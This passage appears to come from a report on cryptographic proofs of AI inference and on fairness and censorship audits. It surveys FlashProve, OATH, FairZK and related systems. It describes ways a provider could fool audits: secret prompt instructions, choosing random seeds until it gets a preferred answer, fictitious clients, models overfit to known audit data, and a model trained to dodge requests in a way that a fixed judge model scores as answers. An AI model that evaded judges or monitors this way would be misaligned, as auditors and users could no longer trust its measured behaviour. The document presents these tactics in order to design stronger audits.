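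Auditors who rely on a FlashProve proof must still trust its checking software. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code. The program that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug there could leak the weights or cause an honest proof to fail, but it couldn't make a correct checker accept a false statement.

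### What the proof has to cover

A proof of which model produced an answer has to cover everything that shapes the answer. A provider that commits only to its weights can add "Do not criticize the finance minister" to every prompt and still truthfully prove that the committed model produced each answer.

| Part | What a provider could do if the proof leaves it out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add a political instruction | Show the prompt to users, or commit to it and prove its use |
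| Filters | Replace a genuine answer with a refusal | Commit to the filters and prove each decision to block |
| Retrieval | Give the model only documents that favor one side | Commit to the search rule and to the collection it searches |
| Memory | Add or delete notes about the user | Let users see the notes, and prove that the model read exactly those |
| Randomness | Generate many answers and send the one it prefers | Take the seed partly from the user |
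| Ending | Cut off the last paragraph | Include the stopping rule |

Sable requires the user to receive the entire input, including the system prompt, and rejects a proof if anything in that input was hidden. Song's design allows secret prompts, because the commitment covers them along with the templates, the number formats and the rule for choosing words. An auditor could then test the system without reading the prompt, and the provider couldn't change the prompt unnoticed. But the first version of the design leaves out separate filter models, which would need their own commitments. It also can't establish whether the results of outside tools are true. If a chatbot searches the live web, a proof can show that the model read five particular articles, but not that an honest search would have returned those five.

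A provider that can choose the random seed can try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes. If only one answer in ten favors the government, the provider has a 90% chance of finding such an answer within 22 attempts. Sable therefore computes the seed from a random number that the user supplies, together with the prompt, the settings and the commitment. No proof can force a provider to answer, so it can still refuse and hope that the user tries again with a number that produces an answer the provider prefers. Solberg therefore suggests counting refusals for each prompt.

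### Buterin's proposal for X

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed in December 2025 that X apply such proofs to its feed. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for ZK-Proofs in Social Media*, he called on the company to "ZK-prove every decision made by the algorithm". He also proposed that X publish its full code after a delay of one to two years. Ideally, it would timestamp posts, likes and reposts on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers so that no single company can rewrite it.

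In practice, X would first commit to its ranking code and the weights of its ranking model. For every feed, it would then prove that the committed ranker, given a list of posts and the user's data, produced the order the user sees. Users would know that X applies one rule to everyone, but not whether the rule is fair. The rule could demote every post that mentions a certain political party, and the proofs would still be valid.

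The delayed release is meant to expose such a rule. Anyone could hash the released files, compare the result with the old commitment and test the ranker for bias. If X removed the rule before publishing the code, the hash would no longer match. The delay presumably makes it harder for spammers to exploit the current rules, but voters wouldn't learn how X ranked posts before an election until a year or two after they voted.

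The release would have to include the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that a newer version of X's code is less transparent than it looks, because the preferences are now in a trained model instead of readable rules. Davide Crapis, who leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, replied to Buterin that X should also disclose what its algorithm optimizes for, which may be more informative to users than millions of weights.

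The timestamps deal with a problem that proofs of ranking can't solve alone. Suppose five posts have scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the feed shows the top three. If X removes the post with 90 points before it runs the ranker, it can correctly prove that the feed should show the posts with 80, 70 and 60, even though it has censored the most relevant post. It could also push a post down the ranking by leaving out 9,000 of its 10,000 likes, or by recording it six hours late if the ranker prefers recent posts.

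With a public record of posts and likes, X would also have to prove that its list is complete, for example that it contains every post from the past 48 hours by accounts the user follows. A missing post would make that proof impossible. To avoid putting every like on the blockchain separately, X could combine each minute's activity into a Merkle tree and publish only the tree's root hash, which comes to 1,440 hashes a day.

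This works only if X can't keep posts out of the record. Users would need to submit the hashes of their posts themselves or get a signed receipt to prove an omission. The rule for which posts are eligible should also be public from the start, or X could hide censorship in it until the code comes out. Some data, such as how long people watched a video, would remain hard to check because only X measures it. Fake accounts could still push posts up with correctly timestamped likes.

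X released code without waiting a year. When Musk announced a release in January 2026, Buterin said he hoped it would be "verifiable and replicable" and suggested delayed audits of anonymized posts and likes, according to BeInCrypto.

### The mathematical assumptions

These guarantees depend on unproven mathematical assumptions. A commitment is binding because nobody knows a practical method for finding a second model with the same value, but mathematicians have not proved that none exists. If someone found such a method, a provider could swap models under an old commitment, or perhaps forge proofs.

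Many proof systems rely on elliptic curves, where it is easy to add a point to itself *n* times but very hard to work out *n* from the result. zkLLM and the system in *NanoZK* (2026) both use commitments based on such curves. Their proofs are small, at 183 kB for zkLLM on Llama 2 and under 4 kB for each part of a layer in NanoZK. A large enough quantum computer could break this kind of cryptography.

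FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions instead. Their proofs are much larger, about 19 MB and 141 MB, but no known quantum attack on hash functions is nearly as powerful. Razzaq reports that Anthropic therefore considers FlashProve secure against quantum computers.

Cryptography faces threats besides quantum computers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rest on different mathematics.

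Outsiders therefore can't tell from the announcement whether it affects any proof system. The reassurance about NIST's standards doesn't necessarily cover FlashProve or Sable, which are not among them. Newer schemes can also be weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected.

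Enclaves and public logs also depend on cryptography, because both use digital signatures, and many of these currently rely on elliptic curves. Recomputation depends on it least, because the auditor checks the answer by running the model. Providers can prepare for a broken scheme by making two commitments to the same model that rest on different cryptographic assumptions. They should do this before either scheme fails, because afterwards nobody could be sure that a new commitment was to the model the auditor tested.

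## Proving that a hidden model has a stated property

A proof of inference shows which model produced an answer, but that model may still be badly biased. Several systems prove, without revealing a committed model, that it meets a stated threshold, such as approving men and women for loans at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. Most of this work concerns small models that make yes-or-no decisions, because their bias can be measured with a simple formula.

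### From commitment to certificate

Suppose a lender wants to prove that its model treats men and women alike. A sound protocol has five steps:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws 20,000 applications at random, half from men and half from women, and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender runs the model on them in private and finds that it approves 52% of the men and 50% of the women.
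4. The lender sends the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, applied to these applications, has a gap of at most 5 points.
5. The auditor checks the proof and signs a certificate that lists the commitment, the test data, the measure and the threshold.

The auditor learns that the gap is within the threshold, but doesn't learn the weights or any individual decision. Customers can later ask for a proof of inference to check that their own decision came from the certified model.

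The lender could also publish all 20,000 decisions, each with its own proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) discusses both options. Outsiders can use the individual decisions to compute other measures, such as the gap between ethnic groups, but also to train a copy of the model. Providers will therefore tend to prefer a proof of the final number alone, while auditors have reason to prefer the full set, since a model can pass on one measure and fail on another.

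### Four systems compared

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the ZKAUDIT system. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) built OATH, and *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of that work. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairZK.

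| System | What the provider proves | Data | Largest models | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAUDIT | How it trained the model, and the result of an agreed calculation | The training data, or a sample of items | Small image classifiers and a film recommender | $0.42 to $10.59 for a censorship audit, $108 for a demographic one |
| Verifiable evaluations | The model's score on a benchmark | A chosen dataset, usually public | 1.07 million parameters (image generator), 250,000 (language model) | 142 seconds per image, 2,781 seconds per token |
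| OATH | The gap in favorable decisions among real clients | Clients' queries | 42.5 million parameters (estimated) | About 10 seconds per query, after the client has the answer |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap in average scores | Population statistics | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds in total |

The systems' time and memory requirements are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. Memory was the main limit for South and colleagues. Their language model was tiny, but the file needed to produce its proofs was 219 GB. At 2,781 seconds per token, proving a 100-token answer would take over three days on one machine. But once the model has written the answer, separate machines can prove the tokens in parallel.

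### A censorship audit of a film recommender

ZKAUDIT's censorship audit tests whether an item ranks lower than the model's scores imply. The provider scores a random sample of other items and proves what share of them the item outscores. If a film outscores 90% of the sample but appears in the bottom half of users' recommendations, something other than the model has lowered its rank.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on a recommender trained on about 900,000 film ratings. Estimating a film's position to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42. Narrowing the margin to 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59.

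The audit can expose a demotion rule applied after the model has scored the items, but not censorship that the model has learned. If the model gives low scores to films that criticize a government, their low ranks match those scores and the auditor finds nothing wrong. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the scores with a separate baseline, as in the amplification tests on social media feeds.

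The low prices also seem to leave out the proof of training. Another audit, which required training the recommender twice, cost $8,456. The $108 demographic audit used photographs of flowers, so it shows what the calculation costs but provides no evidence about how a model treats people. For a real social media feed, the provider would also have to prove that it fetched the right posts from its database and prepared them correctly for the model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest existing methods for both, but did not build the combined system.

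### Fairness on real clients' queries

OATH measures fairness on the queries that clients send. The provider first commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a calibration dataset. Each client signs their query, gets a signed answer and sends the auditor a hash of both, which adds about a quarter of a second per query. Later, the provider proves that the fairness gap across all the recorded queries is below the threshold. The auditor also picks some queries at random, and the provider must fully prove that the committed model answered them.

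Suppose the provider has tampered with answers or records, so that the gap it reports differs from the true one by e. If the auditor checks k queries from each group, then

chance of catching the provider ≥ 1 − (1 − e/2)^k

With 3,800 checks per group, a provider that misreports the gap by 1 percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected. If it misreports the gap by a quarter of a point, the chance is just under 1%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the number of clients, so the overhead per query falls as the service grows. For a simple model, the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop.

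OATH assumes that nobody invents clients and that the provider, the clients and the auditor don't collude. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women. If it can add 300 fictitious women with excellent finances, all of whom the model approves, the women's rate rises to 650 out of 1,300, or 50%, and the gap disappears, even though every proof is still valid. This is hard for a bank, which has to identify its customers, but anyone can open many free chatbot accounts.

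### FairZK's bound without test data

FairZK is fast because the provider proves only a limit on the gap, not individual decisions. The provider calculates this limit from the model's weights and a few population statistics, such as the difference in average income between men and women and how far individuals differ from their group's average. The statistics could come from a census.

A simplified version for a model with a single weighted formula works as follows. Suppose the weights and statistics imply that the two groups' average raw scores differ by 0.2, and that nobody's raw score is more than 0.3 from their group's average. The function that turns raw scores into probabilities rises by at most 0.25 per unit. The groups' average probabilities can then differ by at most

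0.25 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.2

or 20 percentage points. For a neural network, FairZK carries such limits through layer by layer, using the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch an input.

This shortcut proves a weaker statement because the limit has to allow for the worst case. In the example, the true gap could easily be nearer 5 points than 20. The method may therefore fail to prove that a fair model is fair. Zhang and colleagues found that their limits closely tracked the actual fairness of the models they tested, so the limits are more useful for comparing models than for enforcing a fixed threshold.

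FairZK's limit also applies to average scores, which can be close even when decisions differ greatly. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a lender that approves everyone above 0.50 approves all the men and none of the women. Finally, the statistics have to fit the people who apply. Census averages for a region may be quite wrong for one lender's applicants.

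### Certified on known data, wrong on new data

Most other schemes rely on test data, and a certificate can mean little if the provider knows that data in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues built models that a scheme would certify at over 99% accuracy on the audit data but that scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same population. In tests for demographic parity, the gap between groups was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 100 points on other data.

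The cryptography worked correctly, but it proved only that the model was accurate on these 1,000 cases. That doesn't establish that the model is accurate on similar cases, which is what the auditor wanted to know. The auditor could reasonably infer this if the model had been chosen independently of the cases, as with an ordinary random sample. But a provider that sees the cases first can choose a model that does well on them and badly everywhere else. The proof would still be valid, but the auditor couldn't use it to predict how the model will perform for the next customer.

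Adding a proof that the provider trained the model correctly doesn't help, because the provider also chooses the training data. Two standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the problem either. In some experiments, the provider needed to know only a small part of the audit data.

The most extreme results are for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary and shows a smaller effect. On US employment data, one network averaged 89% accuracy on the audit data and 70% on new data. Nobody has shown this effect in a large language model, but such models can memorize a lot of text, so it would be unwise to assume they are safer.

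Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The weakness in three of the six depends on how auditors use the schemes, because the papers suggest using public datasets and don't specify when the provider sees the test data. Of the three that held up, two certify the treatment of clients' live queries. In the third, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test set. Both sides put down deposits, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. Luck coauthored the 2025 version of OATH, one of the three that held up, but the favorable verdict seems fair because the provider can't know future clients' queries when it commits. OATH's first stage would be vulnerable on its own if the provider chose the calibration data.

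The same reasoning applies to systems outside the review. A verifiable evaluation on a public benchmark proves the model's score, but not that it would do equally well on new questions. The ZKAUDIT paper acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against manipulated training data. FairZK uses no test cases, so a provider can't prepare for them, but one that could influence the population statistics would have a similar advantage.

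### Commit first, then draw the test data

Following the order of the lender's protocol above fixes this. The auditor waits until the provider has committed, then draws fresh test data that is independent of the model and its training data.

Luck and colleagues prove that a pass then supports a conclusion about the whole population, even if the provider is dishonest. For demographic parity, let t be the largest gap that the auditor wants to accept, d a safety margin and n the number of test cases in the smaller group. The auditor passes the model if the measured gap is at most t + 2d. A model whose true gap is above t + 4d passes with a probability of at most

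4 × e^(−2nd²)

In the lender's case, where n is 10,000, setting t to 1 point and d to 2 points gives a threshold of 5 points. A model with a true gap above 9 points then has at most about a 0.13% chance of passing. This formula is very cautious because it has to hold for any approval rates. The ordinary margin of error for samples of this size is only about 1.4 points either way. Auditors can use a test with a tighter margin, provided they know how often it wrongly passes a model.

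Even when the steps happen in the right order, a provider that fails can try again. If it submits many slightly different versions of a biased model, one can eventually pass, just as testing many topics eventually produces a false alarm. The auditor should therefore record every attempt in a public log and make the test stricter after each failure.

Once the provider has seen the test data, the auditor can't use it again for the next version of the model. Luck and colleagues list three alternatives: collecting new data for each audit, auditing live queries continuously, or using further cryptography to hide the test data from the provider even during the audit. Each has drawbacks. New data can be expensive when it needs correct answers, such as medical diagnoses, but it is cheaper for measures like refusal rates and approval gaps, which don't need them.

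The auditor also shouldn't be able to pick test cases that suit a particular verdict. *AudiFair* describes a protocol that uses coin tossing to help generate the test data, so that a dishonest party can't manipulate the data. Its designers tried the protocol on decision trees and neural networks.

Fresh data must also come from a large enough source. If an auditor always draws from the same public list of 2,000 prompts, the provider can prepare for all 2,000. A random draw then supports a conclusion about the list, but not about the prompts that users write.

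### The distance to political bias and censorship

None of the four systems has measured political slant. Subtracting one approval rate from another is uncontroversial, but there is no agreed formula for slant. A provider could prove that its model scored 95% for even-handedness under a particular set of instructions, but a critic who rejects those instructions would have no reason to accept the certificate. For soft censorship, the closest thing to a formula is the share of listed facts that an answer mentions, which requires someone to choose the facts.

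If a judge model scores answers that stay hidden, the provider has to prove the judge's verdicts as well as the model's answers, and the certified result includes the judge's errors. Suppose a chatbot refuses 14% of left-leaning requests and 14% of right-leaning ones, but the judge detects 95% of the refusals on one side and 80% on the other. The measured rates are 13.3% and 11.2%, so the chatbot fails a test with a tolerance of 2 points even though it refuses both sides equally often. The same errors could hide a real gap in the other direction.

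Model size is the third obstacle, though it is less serious than it was. Llama 4 Maverick has about 8,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in FairZK's tests. FairZK's shortcut is unlikely to work for Maverick, because it covers yes-or-no models whose inputs are features with known averages, and a prompt has no such features. The alternative is to prove every answer in the test. FlashProve has made this feasible for models of Maverick's size.

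Proofs about language models are also starting to cover more than single answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that hidden weights give a stated score on public sequences of text. The score measures the model's training objective and is unrelated to politics. If the provider knows the sequences before it commits, the result has the same weakness as any test on known data.

### A certificate that is possible today

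Hard refusals are the most promising place to start, because they are easy to recognize and to count. A provider and an auditor could certify a refusal-rate gap as follows:

1. They agree on the measure, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a judge model with public weights, and publish the judge's hash.
2. The provider commits to its model and system prompt and to any filters.
3. The auditor draws 2,600 new pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning requests, which the provider has never seen.
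4. The provider answers all 5,200 requests and proves each answer.
5. The auditor publishes the requests, answers and proofs, and anyone can run the judge and recompute the gap.

Publishing the answers means the proof doesn't have to include the judge, but it also gives competitors 5,200 examples of the model's writing. The number of pairs comes from the earlier equivalence test, which assumed refusal rates near 14% and independent pairs.

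With FlashProve's default setting, the provider would need a separate proof for each token. Refusals usually show within the first 100 tokens, so proving only those tokens would take 520,000 proofs. At FlashProve's reported speed of about 9 seconds per request on one GPU, that is roughly 1,350 GPU-hours, or about 14 hours on 100 GPUs. A large provider could afford this, though it is a lot of computing for one number. Proving only a random sample would save little, because by OATH's formula the auditor would have to check nearly half the answers on each side, about 1,200, to be 95% sure of catching a half-point distortion.

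This certificate would apply only to a model that always picks its most likely token, and it would not cover refusals that come late in an answer. Any filters would need separate proofs.

Even with fresh prompts, a provider that knows which fixed judge the auditor will use can fit its model to that judge. It could train the model to decline in a way that the judge counts as an answer, for example with two paragraphs of general remarks that never address the request. To make this harder, the auditor could list several judges in advance and pick one at random after the provider has committed. Having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, as is usual, would also help expose such a model.

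If the public trusts the hardware, a secure enclave could do the same job with much less computation. It would run the committed model with its usual settings and filters, apply the judge and sign the resulting gap. The answers could stay private, and the test could cover complete answers generated with normal randomness.
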